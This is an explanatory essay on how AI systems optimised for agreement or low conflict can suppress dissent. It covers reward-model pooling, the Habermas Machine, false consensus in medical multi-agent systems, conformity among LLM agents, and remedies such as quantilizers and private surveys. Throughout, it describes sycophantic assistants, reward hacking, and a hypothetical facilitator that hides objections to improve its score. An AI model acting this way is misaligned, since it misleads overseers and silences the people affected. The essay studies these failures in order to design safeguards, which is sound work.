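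Nearly indifferent raters would lose little from this, but in a divided staff, 40% almost never get the summary they need. A developer who recorded each rater's group could train separate reward models, or train for the worst-served group, but pooled data make both impossible.

### When the majority loses

With more than two kinds of answer, pooling does not always favour the majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, while 40% rank them B, C, A. Suppose also that developers compare every pair equally often and fit a reward model in the usual way.

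When the reward model fits the data best, each answer's predicted win rates against the others have the same total as its actual win rates. An answer with a higher total must therefore have a higher reward, so the model ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters place it above the others.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total | Reward |
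|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 | 0 |

B gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer A to it. If the starting model gives all three answers equally often, B appears about 95% of the time at β = 10. B may be a reasonable compromise, because nobody ranks it last and 40% of raters rank A last.

But the result depends on C, which nobody ranks first. If the developers had left C out of the comparisons, A would have had the higher reward and B would have nearly vanished instead. The people who choose which answers to compare can therefore affect the outcome without changing anyone's preferences.

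Sycophancy can make a model look fairer to minorities than it is. Suppose 60 employees favour a Sunday stock count, 40 favour Friday, and each says so before asking an AI assistant for its opinion. A perfectly sycophantic assistant recommends Sunday 60 times and Friday 40 times, so its answers match the split among employees. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that a system can represent many views across its conversations while offering each user only their own. The 60 employees who want Sunday would never hear from the assistant why anyone prefers Friday.

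## Systems that treat agreement as success

A sycophantic assistant can please all its users by giving each a different answer. An AI system can also write one statement for a whole group and try to win as many endorsements as possible, using agreement as a proxy for common ground. Other systems let several AI agents discuss a question and accept the answer they agree on, using agreement as a proxy for correctness.

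### How the Habermas Machine works

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler et al. (2024) tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which mediates group discussions of social and political issues. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people use language to reach mutual understanding rather than to manipulate one another.

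Each participant writes an opinion, and a language model drafts several candidate statements for the group. As *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) explains, a second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select one. Participants then write critiques of the selected statement, which the system uses to revise it.

Suppose five employees are discussing when to count the stock, and the model drafts "Count on Friday", "Count on Sunday" and "Choose a day that is fair to everyone". These are the predicted rankings, all invented:

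| Employees | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Friday | A fair day | Sunday |
| 2 | Sunday | A fair day | Friday |
| 1 | A fair day | Sunday | Friday |

"A fair day" beats both Friday and Sunday by three votes to two. A voting rule that picks the candidate that wins all its head-to-head contests will therefore select "a fair day", although it is the only candidate that doesn't name a day.

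### Human mediators and minority views

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* reports that the 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, puts the preference at just over 56%, which is fairly modest given that indifference would give 50%.

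The machine's treatment of minority opinions matters more for the argument about suppressed dissent. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), an essay by the machine's developers, reports that the first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers. The statements revised after the critiques tended to give the minority more than its proportional weight. They also won more approval than the first statements, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort participants had put in.

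This is the opposite of what the staff forum's facilitator does with objections. One likely reason is that the majority already endorses the first statement, so most further endorsements would have to come from people who object to it. A score that counts only recorded objections creates no incentive to address those people's concerns, since their silence scores as well as their agreement.

### Objections to aiming at consensus

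Zaghouani summarises two critics who object to the machine's aim. One of them, Volpe (2025), argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in deliberation, which they lack if they cannot contest how someone else represents their views. Volpe adds that Habermas did not want deliberation steered towards consensus, and treated consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion.

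The results answer part of this objection. Participants could criticise the first statement, and their criticisms changed the next one in ways that particularly benefited the minority. But the machine still determined how each criticism affected the next statement. A high endorsement rate also can't answer Volpe's main complaint, which is about making endorsement the aim.

Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the choices of target, training data and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. The findings about minorities illustrate this. Giving a minority extra weight is a fault if the statement should mirror the group, but a merit if it should stop the majority from ignoring serious objections. Researchers can measure that weight in an experiment, but the result cannot settle which view is right. A human chair faces the same choice, though a machine that mediates thousands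 of discussions applies one answer to all of them.

Palomo Hernández also argues, with Oleart, that such technology takes the politics out of public decisions and bypasses the organisations that normally represent people. Experiments on small discussions have little bearing on this argument. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts that the machine's results are statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation.

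### Endorsement and settlement

People can endorse the same statement without settling their dispute. "A day that is fair to everyone", like the earlier notice's promise of "fair weekend cover", may win support only because it is vague.

Tessler et al. have evidence that more than the wording changed. Groups were less divided after the machine mediated their discussion, while groups whose members only shared their opinions were not. If the machine's statements had just hidden the disagreement, people's own positions would have had no reason to converge.

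It is still unclear why the participants converged. The machine does not provide information about the issue, as *Democratic AI is Possible* points out, so any new reasons had to come from the participants. A well-written statement may have helped people understand those reasons better than a list of opinions did. It may also have moved some people simply because it appeared to be the group's view, but that would not count as settling a disagreement by reasons.

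People also agree more easily on a political statement than on a decision that someone must carry out. The company could test a statement by asking the five employees separately which day it commits them to. If they name different days, they have agreed on the wording but not on the day.

A study of a related system, *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), suggests that what people see while pursuing agreement matters. The researchers asked 44 American university students to write policies on the minimum wage and on hiring domestic or foreign workers. An AI had interviewed 90 people, and a language model predicted how much each of them would support each draft. The students could revise their drafts to raise the predicted support, and those who won the most received a $50 bonus.

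All the students saw how support was distributed, but only some could also hear recordings of the interviewees explaining their views. Those students reported understanding other perspectives better, and their policies acknowledged more viewpoints. Both groups were trying to improve the same number, so the difference came from access to the interviewees' reasons. But the study was small and preliminary, and the interviewees never voted on the policies. Ravi and colleagues found that the model matched the positions interviewees had stated beforehand 82% of the time.

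### Medical agents that reach a consensus

Some developers build medical AI systems from several language-model agents. Each agent plays a specialist, such as a radiologist, and the system combines their opinions into one answer. Doctors who receive a unanimous answer may reasonably take the agreement as a sign that the agents have checked one another's work.

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined how medical multi-agent systems reach agreement. They tested six architectures on six sets of medical questions, with four language-model settings for each set, and ran 100 cases of every combination, or 14,400 in all. The groups were more accurate than a single model in some settings, but often less accurate where the single model was already strong.

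The researchers identified ten types of failure by reading 720 logs of agents' discussions. Two clinical experts then labelled 360 other logs and found no further types. For the main study, an AI auditor called MedAgentAudit checked each case at fixed points without changing the discussion.

To validate the auditor, Zhu and colleagues randomly chose 400 of its verdicts, 20 positive and 20 negative for each type of failure. Three medical experts judged each one, and the majority view served as the correct answer. The auditor missed 6 failures and raised 48 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real failures it found with the share of its alarms that were right, was 0.845 out of 1. The experts' agreement was good but far from perfect (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.631), so the correct answers themselves involved some judgement.

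| Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|
| Agents repeat their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence | 98.42% |
| Authority bias: the answer relies on an agent's role instead of the evidence | 28.76% |
| Agents leave a conflict unresolved in discussion | 9.33% |
| The system overlooks contradictions in the agents' reasoning | 5.48% |
| An incorrect consensus suppresses a correct minority view | 5.11% |

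The first figure is less serious than it looks, because a case counts as a failure if the problem appears anywhere in it, and a long discussion can easily include one repetition. The contradictions are more revealing. In one example, several agents chose the same option for incompatible reasons, and the system wrote a single consensus answer. At least some of those reasons must have been wrong, but a vote count would show only agreement.

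Authority bias can override the majority. In another example, the system gave one role extra weight and so followed an answer that fewer agents supported. Deferring to a role in this way also ends a disagreement without anyone checking who is right.

Zhu and colleagues report that authority bias rose from 35.30% of checks at the first synthesis step, where the system combines the agents' views, to 68.75% at the third. Only 28.76% of audited cases showed the bias at any point, so the first figure can't cover every audited case. The rise may also reflect which cases reached the third step. If a system stops when its agents agree, only the more contested cases continue, and agents may be more likely to defer in those cases from the start. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that further discussion makes a typical case worse.

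### What the 5.11% leaves out

The auditor found a suppressed correct minority in about 5% of cases, but this figure is somewhat uncertain because the auditor makes mistakes. Across all ten failures in the validation sample, 24% of its positive verdicts and 3% of its negative ones were wrong. If those averages held for this failure, the auditor would have correctly flagged about 3.9% of cases and missed another 2.8%, for a true rate of nearly 7%. But the estimate of missed cases rests on only six errors, and if the auditor missed none, the true rate would be about 4%.

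The share of cases that had a correct minority to suppress matters more, because it determines whether a rate of 5.11% is fairly good or terrible. If half of all cases had one, the systems suppressed about one in ten correct minorities, but if only 10% did, they suppressed about half.

The figure also excludes every case in which all the agents made the same mistake, because a unanimous group has no minority. A system whose agents copied one another from the start would score perfectly on this measure, however many wrong answers it gave. Discussion can also spread an error until no agent is left to object to it. In one pathology case, an agent that had picked the right answer misread a specimen label as a surgical clamp, and the discussion amplified the misreading.

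The study is therefore good evidence that these systems can lose correct dissent, but 5.11% is too low and too hard to interpret to show that they usually do. The study also does not show that training caused the losses, because Zhu and colleagues audited how the systems ran and did not train agents to agree.

### How strongly AI agents follow a majority

*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, August 2026), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, describes new research. The main paper, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, examines decisions with no right answer.

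The researchers randomly gave each agent in a group one of two arbitrary opinions. They then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it all the others' current opinions, and asked it to choose again. The agents did not remember earlier rounds, and nobody told them to agree. The researchers tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, with every agent in a group running the same model.

Let m be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second. In nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

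P = ½[tanh(k·m) + 1],

where k is the "majority force", the strength of the pull towards the larger side. (The researchers write it as β, the symbol for optimisation pressure in the earlier formulas.) Suppose the group is split 60 to 40, so that m = 0.2. If k is 1, an agent joins the larger side about 60% of the time, which merely reproduces the split. If k is 3, it does so about 77% of the time, and the majority grows. Below 1 the majority shrinks, so the group cannot reach agreement except by chance.

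An earlier version of the paper, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), reports that in groups of 50, agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while those running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. The majority force usually weakened as groups grew. Agreement became impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000.

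*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reproduces the curve and attributes the limit to perception. On this account, agents recognise a large majority in a list of any length, but find a narrow one harder to detect as the list grows. De Marzo and colleagues had found no major differences between models on simple counting tasks, which is some evidence against that explanation.

Following the majority was harmless in this experiment, and the agents had no other basis for choosing. ScienceAlert's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* stresses that there was no correct answer, reward or practical consequence. The results show how easily such groups agree, but they don't show that an agent will give up a view it has reason to hold.

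### Groups that agree against their own leanings

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the arbitrary options with 100 pairs of real opinions and tested nine models. Many models lean towards one side of a pair, so the formula becomes

P = ½[tanh(k(m + h)) + 1],

where h is the strength of that leaning. With k = 2 and h = 0.2 (illustrative values), an agent in an evenly divided group chooses its favoured opinion 69% of the time. If 95% of the group holds the other opinion, it chooses its favoured one only about 6% of the time. A large group that starts there will tend to stay there, with about 94% of the agents on the side that they lean against.

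In the simulations, 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B favoured classifying people by gender self-identification over biological sex when they started evenly divided. When 45 of the 50 started out favouring biological sex, almost every run ended there. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the agents always returned to renewable energy. The researchers estimated that Gemma agents could get stuck on the opinion they would otherwise not favour in more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT.

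De Marzo and colleagues call such outcomes "misaligned", but they mean only that the group ends up opposed to the side it would choose from an even start, which need not be the better side. They also warn that a small number of hostile agents could permanently tip a group, but in their main illustration it took 35 agents with fixed opinions to tip a group of 50.

The simulations are still a clear example of agreement that hides the agents' leanings. An observer who saw only the final votes would find almost no disagreement, and could discover those leanings only by questioning the agents under other conditions.

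### When the majority is plainly wrong

In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) asked 12 open models to match lines, colours or numbers of dots, much as Asch's subjects matched lines. They used only images that a model answered correctly on its own, then presented the wrong answer to it as the other participants' choice.

In most models, the probability of a wrong answer kept rising as the number of mistaken participants grew towards ten, and in some it approached certainty. Conformity in people usually levels off after three or four participants. Models conformed more on harder images, but they sometimes conformed even when they were confident in the right answer.

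Breaking the unanimity greatly reduced conformity, as it did with Asch's subjects. The main model tested, Qwen2.5 32B, conformed much less when a fifth of the listed answers were correct, and hardly at all when half were. A system that drops a correct minority answer from its summary may therefore cause other agents to repeat the majority's mistake. Models also conformed more to answers attributed to scientists or judges, and less to those attributed to children or chatbots.

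Most models conformed more when told that other participants would see their answers. Bellina and colleagues compare this to people's wish to fit in. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) argues that social pressure has no meaningful counterpart in language models, and finds that how far a model conforms depends on what the consensus answer is. A model may treat the other answers as evidence, or continue a pattern it learned from human writing. For a developer deciding whether to trust agreement, the cause matters less than the risk that showing agents one another's answers will make them wrong.

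The models had between 3 and 34 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to today's largest systems. The puzzles also gave little indication that the other participants were lying. Following a majority is often sensible when the others have seen evidence that one lacks.

### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement is strong evidence that an answer is correct when people or agents judge separately and tend to make different mistakes. Suppose five agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will be right on about 16.8% of questions and all five wrong on about 0.2%, so a unanimous answer is almost certainly correct.

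Now suppose that on one question in five, the other four agents copy the first. Copying does not change how often any agent is right, but it greatly changes what agreement means:

| How the agents answer | All five agree | Right when all five agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 17% | 99% |
| Four copy the first on one question in five | 34% | 82% |
| Four always copy the first | 100% | 70% |

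A developer who picked the system with the most agreement would choose the one whose agreement is worthless. Stopping the discussion once the agents agree has a similar effect, because the agents that copy will always stop after the first round. Agreement, the proxy, rises with each row down the table, while the unanimous answers become less reliable.

Agents that run on the same model, or learned from the same mistaken textbook, may make the same error without communicating. Giving five copies of a model different job titles does little to make their errors independent. A developer can check for shared errors by recording each agent's answer before it sees the others' answers, then testing whether the agents are wrong together more often than they would be by chance.

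Agents that communicate can still improve an answer if one contributes a fact that the others can verify. Their agreement is then as reliable as their checking, and counting each agent as an independent source would overstate the evidence. Discussion can also use more computation than its benefits justify. Zaghouani cites a benchmark by Kaushal and Singh (2025) in which choosing the best of several answers outperformed the best method of deliberation between language models by a factor of six, while using less computation.

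## Objectives that leave room for dissent

A company that wants fewer disputes but still wants to hear about them can change its AI facilitator's objective. It can limit how hard the facilitator optimises its score, measure more than public objections, add protections for minorities, or reward disagreement itself. Each change creates new ways to game the score, and most require information that the conflict count doesn't contain.

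### Stopping before the goal falls

Developers who stop training early need to know when to stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule from geometry. It describes each policy, or way of choosing actions, by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then fill a flat-sided shape, and each reward is a direction in which policies score higher on that reward. The proxy and the goal are two of these directions, with an angle between them.

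Training begins by moving roughly in the proxy's direction, which also improves performance on the goal if the angle between the two directions is below 90°. When training reaches a side of the shape, it can only move along that side, and moving along some sides improves performance on the proxy while reducing performance on the goal.

Suppose the developers are confident that the angle between the proxy and the goal is at most 30°. If training starts to slide in a direction more than 60° from the proxy, the goal could lie 30° from the proxy on the other side. The slide would then be more than 90° from the goal and would move away from it, so the developers should stop. In general, if θ is the largest angle they think possible, they stop when the proxy gained per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the gain from moving straight in the proxy's direction. For 30°, the threshold is half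 that gain.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this early-stopping rule in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent must cross. Without the rule, performance on the goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. With it, performance never fell, but stopping early lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule therefore suits cases where avoiding harm matters more than getting the best result.

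If the true angle is larger than θ, the outcome can be as bad as if the developers had not stopped. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with an expensive but accurate check on the goal, such as expert judgement. In the staff forum, that would mean asking people privately whether they still object. The rule also assumes that the first steps help. They don't if the facilitator starts by hiding objections, as it does in the warehouse case when its budget is small.

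The company could instead stop rewarding reductions in objections below, say, five per thread. Manheim recommends limits of this kind, but warns that a limit can become a target. He cites a case in which regulators capped airline crews' working hours, and airlines then tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as how often human moderators take each action. It ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and chooses among those at random. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the method, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so with q = 0.1 the expected harm is at most ten times that of following the base distribution.

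The numbers in this example come from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), and the forum labels are invented.

| Action | Base probability | Proxy score | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the proposal amended | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Post a bland reply | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Hide the objection | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

A system that maximises the proxy always hides the objection. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 keeps the best-scoring half of the base distribution, which consists of the 2% that hides and 48 of the 49 points that amend. It therefore hides the objection 4% of the time and amends the proposal 96% of the time. Smaller values of q give these results:

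| q | Hides the objection | Average proxy score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base distribution) | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.621 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.624 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.628 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

The proxy score rises with each row of the table, so a company that watched only the score would keep lowering q. Demski and Garrabrant warn about this temptation and add that failure may come suddenly.

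A quantilizer also depends on decent behaviour in the base distribution. If the moderators had hidden objections 30% of the time and chosen each of the other two actions 35% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 would hide 60% of objections. Average acceptability would be 0.60, compared with about 0.65 for the moderators. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) finds the same weakness in a small mathematical model of another bounded method. When the proxy overrated rare, poor outputs, the method raised the true reward from 0.31 to 0.60. When the proxy overrated an output that was already common, the true reward fell to 0.04.

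*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee requires a limit on how far the proxy can underrate an action. A conflict count meets this condition if people file only objections they hold, because unfiled objections can only make a forum look better than it is. If two objections per thread go unfiled under the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will leave at most four unfiled on average. With q = 0.1 the maximum rises to 20, which offers little protection in a thread where ten people object.

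Carey tested quantilizers trained on human demonstrations in three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a robot hop, and playing pinball. A system that maximised the proxy gamed it in all three, and the quantilizers did better. But they did somewhat worse than imitating the demonstrations in two tasks, including pinball, the only one where the guarantee applied. They clearly beat imitation only in hopping, with q = 0.01. This is weak evidence that a company would gain much by using a quantilizer instead of a facilitator that copied good moderators.

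The guarantee also weakens when decisions repeat. Suppose a complaint disappears for good only if the facilitator hides it five times in a row. Moderators who hide complaints 2% of the time would bury one for good about three times in a billion. A quantilizer that hides them 20% of the time would do so about three times in 10,000, which is 100,000 times as often. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

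### Softer selection among answers

Language models that choose among several answers can use a similar idea, soft best-of-n, which makes higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen without always picking the top one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that hedging strategies significantly outperform ordinary best-of-n sampling.

The gain can be modest, though. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on models that control robots, with 75 candidates at each choice. Without selection, a model completed 43.8% of tasks safely, and the better settings raised that by about 8–9 percentage points. Very soft selection lost most of that gain, and no single setting was best on both of the study's measures under every type of scoring error.

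*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead penalises high-scoring answers that look unlike typical ones. On school mathematics problems, accuracy kept rising as the model sampled more answers, whereas with ordinary best-of-n it rose and then fell. In a forum, however, an accurate summary of a new complaint also looks unusual, so the facilitator might reject it for a blander one.

### Measuring more than one thing

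A company can make the score harder to game by adding measures. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that combining several reward models reduced overoptimisation in the kind of experiment that Gao and colleagues ran with a "gold" model. But Manheim warns that extra metrics achieve little if people can exploit them all in the same way. Formal objections, angry replies and complaints, for example, all fall when staff stop using the forum. Resignations and faults found after a decision are better additions, because suppressing dissent would tend to increase them.

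Manheim also suggests keeping some metrics secret, randomising their weights, or fixing part of the formula only after people have acted. These methods make gaming less rewarding, but they can seem unfair, and people can work out a secret metric by seeing who gets rewarded. Secrecy works even less well with an AI system in training. If a hidden measure feeds into the system's reward, training pushes the system towards whatever raises that measure, even if the measure is never described to it. A company that wants an independent check must therefore keep at least one measure out of the training score.

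### An audit of public and private opinion

The most useful measure to keep out of the objective is private disagreement. Suppose a company anonymously asks all 400 of its staff whether they object to its weekend policy, then asks again after the facilitator has run for a year. Over that year, public objections fall from 40 to 10, with each person filing at most one.

| | Public objections | Private disagreement | Objectors who file |
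|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 38% (152 people) | 26% |
| After, case 1 | 10 | 36% (144 people) | 7% |
| After, case 2 | 10 | 12% (48 people) | 21% |

In case 1, almost as many people object as before, but far fewer of them say so. The company should suspect suppression and look for a hidden button, a longer form or managers who punish objectors. The survey doesn't prove suppression, since staff might have stopped filing because they had already made their point.

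In case 2, private disagreement has fallen nearly as steeply as public objections, and people who object are almost as willing to file as before. Settlement is therefore more likely, but the figures could have other causes. Private disagreement would also be 12% if 104 of the 152 objectors had resigned and the company had replaced them with people who liked the policy. Surveying the same people both times and questioning those who leave would reveal such turnover.

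It is harder to rule out that the facilitator changed people's preferences, because it may have worn them down. The company can ask staff why they changed their minds and check whether the policy changed or anyone answered their objections. It could also compare them with staff who never used the facilitator. If opinion shifted without a new reason or a better policy, the low figure is poor evidence that the disagreement was settled.

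An average can also hide a group that nobody has helped. If the staff are 300 day workers and 100 night workers, the 48 remaining objectors could be 10 day workers and 38 night workers, and disagreement on the night shift would still be 38%. Manheim recommends comparing subgroups directly for a similar reason, which is that overall results can be the opposite of the results for every subgroup.

The audit fails if people don't believe it is anonymous. As a precaution, each person can toss a coin privately and answer "I object" on heads, but truthfully on tails. If 38% really object, about 69% will give that answer, and nobody can tell which of them meant it. The method adds random error, so a small company may struggle to detect a modest change.

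Managers can also game the survey by choosing questions that invite favourable answers or by running it just after a pay rise, so someone who gains nothing from a good result should run it. If the company adds the survey results to the facilitator's score, the facilitator has a reason to influence the answers.

### Protecting minorities in the objective

Maximin training scores each option by how well it serves the group it serves worst, so a majority can't outvote a smaller group through size alone. In this invented example, staff rate three stock-count plans on a scale from 0 to 1.

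| Plan | 300 day staff | 96 night staff | 4 people against any change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count on Sunday | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| Count on Sunday, night staff exempt | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| Keep Friday | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

A facilitator that maximises the average recommends Sunday for everyone. If the company recognises only day and night staff, and includes the four opponents among the day staff, a maximin facilitator recommends the exemption. If the four count as a separate group, it recommends Friday, because that plan's lowest group rating is higher than any other plan's, and four people have then vetoed a plan that 396 others greatly prefer.

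The result thus depends on who draws the boundaries between groups. Each group can also gain by exaggerating how badly a plan serves it. A minimum group size would limit vetoes but leave the smallest minorities without protection.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a method that maximises the worst-case result across possible goals, rather than across groups of people. It rewards movement in the proxy's direction and penalises sideways movement. If the goal could lie up to 30° from the proxy, each unit of sideways movement cancels 0.58 units of forward movement. Developers could treat each group's wishes as a possible goal, but the method would protect only groups whose wishes lie within the assumed angle of the proxy. A minority that wants something very different might therefore go unprotected, even though it might need protection most.

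A company can also protect dissent with rules. It could require a minority report, a statement of the main objections attached to every summary. A facilitator might write a weak version of the objections, so the objectors should write the report or approve it. The company could also keep objections in a record that the facilitator can't edit. Each objection would stay open until its author withdrew it or someone outside the project closed it with a written reason. This would stop the facilitator from hiding objections, but not from discouraging people from raising them or writing vague proposals.

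These rules take time to follow, and people can abuse them. If an employee filed forty objections to delay a budget, the company would have to answer all of them. If a decision had to wait until every objector was satisfied, anyone could block it. Community Notes has a milder version of this problem, since a small camp can keep an accurate note hidden. The company could guarantee a recorded answer without giving anyone a veto, though that offers little to people who keep losing.

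### Rewarding disagreement

If low conflict is a dangerous target, a company might reward its facilitator for producing dissent. Research by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth suggests that this would work badly if the dissent was not sincere. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the prevailing view. Participants knew the advocate held the assigned position, knew the advocate did not, or did not know either way. The sincere dissenter produced better results than all three, judged by the number and quality of solutions.

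An earlier study by Nemeth's group found that a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a case. A dissenter gave scripted arguments for a high sum, either as a sincere opinion or at the experimenter's request. Because the arguments were identical, they could not explain any difference in how people responded. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to a devil's advocate because they can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

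These experiments measured thoughts and solutions, not whether groups made the right decision, so they don't show that devil's advocates are useless. Asch's dissenters, who greatly reduced conformity, were also actors, but his subjects believed the dissenters were sincere.

A dissent quota would likely encourage insincere objections. Suppose the company rewards the facilitator for every thread with at least five objections. To use invented figures, finding a real fault takes 5 units of effort, and getting another AI system to write an objection takes 1. The facilitator can then fill the quota with five empty objections for the same effort as finding one real fault. Staff may learn to skip all objections, including sincere ones from colleagues. Vishwarupe and colleagues feared a similar result if developers trained models on their Pluralistic Repair Score.

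Rewarding only objections that change a proposal would exclude empty ones. But managers who shared in the reward could post proposals with deliberate mistakes for the facilitator to find, much as the cobra breeders bred snakes to collect the bounty.

### Reflection before discussion

The company could help people prepare to discuss objections without trying to change how many there are. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this approach with 1,173 people in the United States. Each person read about a disputed policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. For the next seven minutes, some talked with an AI chatbot, some wrote down their thoughts in response to similar questions, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed the policy by text for ten minutes in groups of three,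 without AI.

The chatbot asked what people knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Its instructions were not to persuade anyone or make their views less extreme.

The researchers scored the 391 discussions on an index that covers justification, respect, engagement and efforts to build consensus. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations above the control groups and 0.27 above those that had reflected in writing. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored higher than the median control group. The advantage over the control groups rose to 0.38 when members started with opposing views, and there was no clear benefit when they didn't.

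The index is itself a proxy, and its scores came from Gemma 4 31B, the same language model that ran the chatbot. People may have picked up phrases from the chatbot that the model then rated highly. The researchers compared the ratings with another model's and had people check 108 messages, which makes this less worrying but doesn't rule it out.

The index also counts efforts to build consensus as a sign of quality, and opinions converged most in the chatbot groups. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the most extreme members shrank by 0.56 points during discussion in those groups, compared with 0.37 in the control groups. A company intent on reducing conflict might value that convergence for its own sake rather than as a sign of good discussion. However, people's opinions moved by about the same amount overall in all three conditions, and in the same direction. People who used the chatbot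 had changed their minds earlier. This is some evidence that the chatbot did not steer them, though Li and colleagues accept that a supposedly neutral system could still influence people in subtle ways.

The trial's main attraction is that the chatbot took no part in the discussion and was not rewarded for a quiet one, so it had no incentive to silence anybody. This advantage would disappear if a company trained the chatbot to raise the index or speed up agreement. Strangers in an anonymous experiment also had little to lose by speaking frankly, whereas employees might reasonably fear that their managers would read what they told the chatbot.

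### Comparing the remedies

A private survey can support other remedies by helping a company judge when to stop training, showing that its choice of q is too aggressive, and identifying groups that a maximin objective should protect. The company would still need rules to make objecting safe, because a survey can't do that.

| Remedy | What the company must know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | How far the proxy can differ from the goal | Harm begins at once, or the assumed angle is too small |
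| Quantilizer | A base distribution in which bad actions are rare | Suppression is already common, or decisions repeat |
| Several metrics | Which measures suppression would not improve | One trick improves them all |
| Private survey | What people say when they feel safe | People distrust it, leave, or change their minds under pressure |
| Maximin training | Which groups exist and how well each option serves them | A tiny group gets a veto, or groups exaggerate |
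| Minority reports and rules against hiding | What the objections are and whether someone has answered them | The facilitator deters objections, or people file them to cause delay |
| Dissent quota | Which objections are sincere and useful | Empty objections fill the quota |
| AI-guided reflection | Whether discussion improves by an independent measure | The chatbot steers people, or employees don't trust it |
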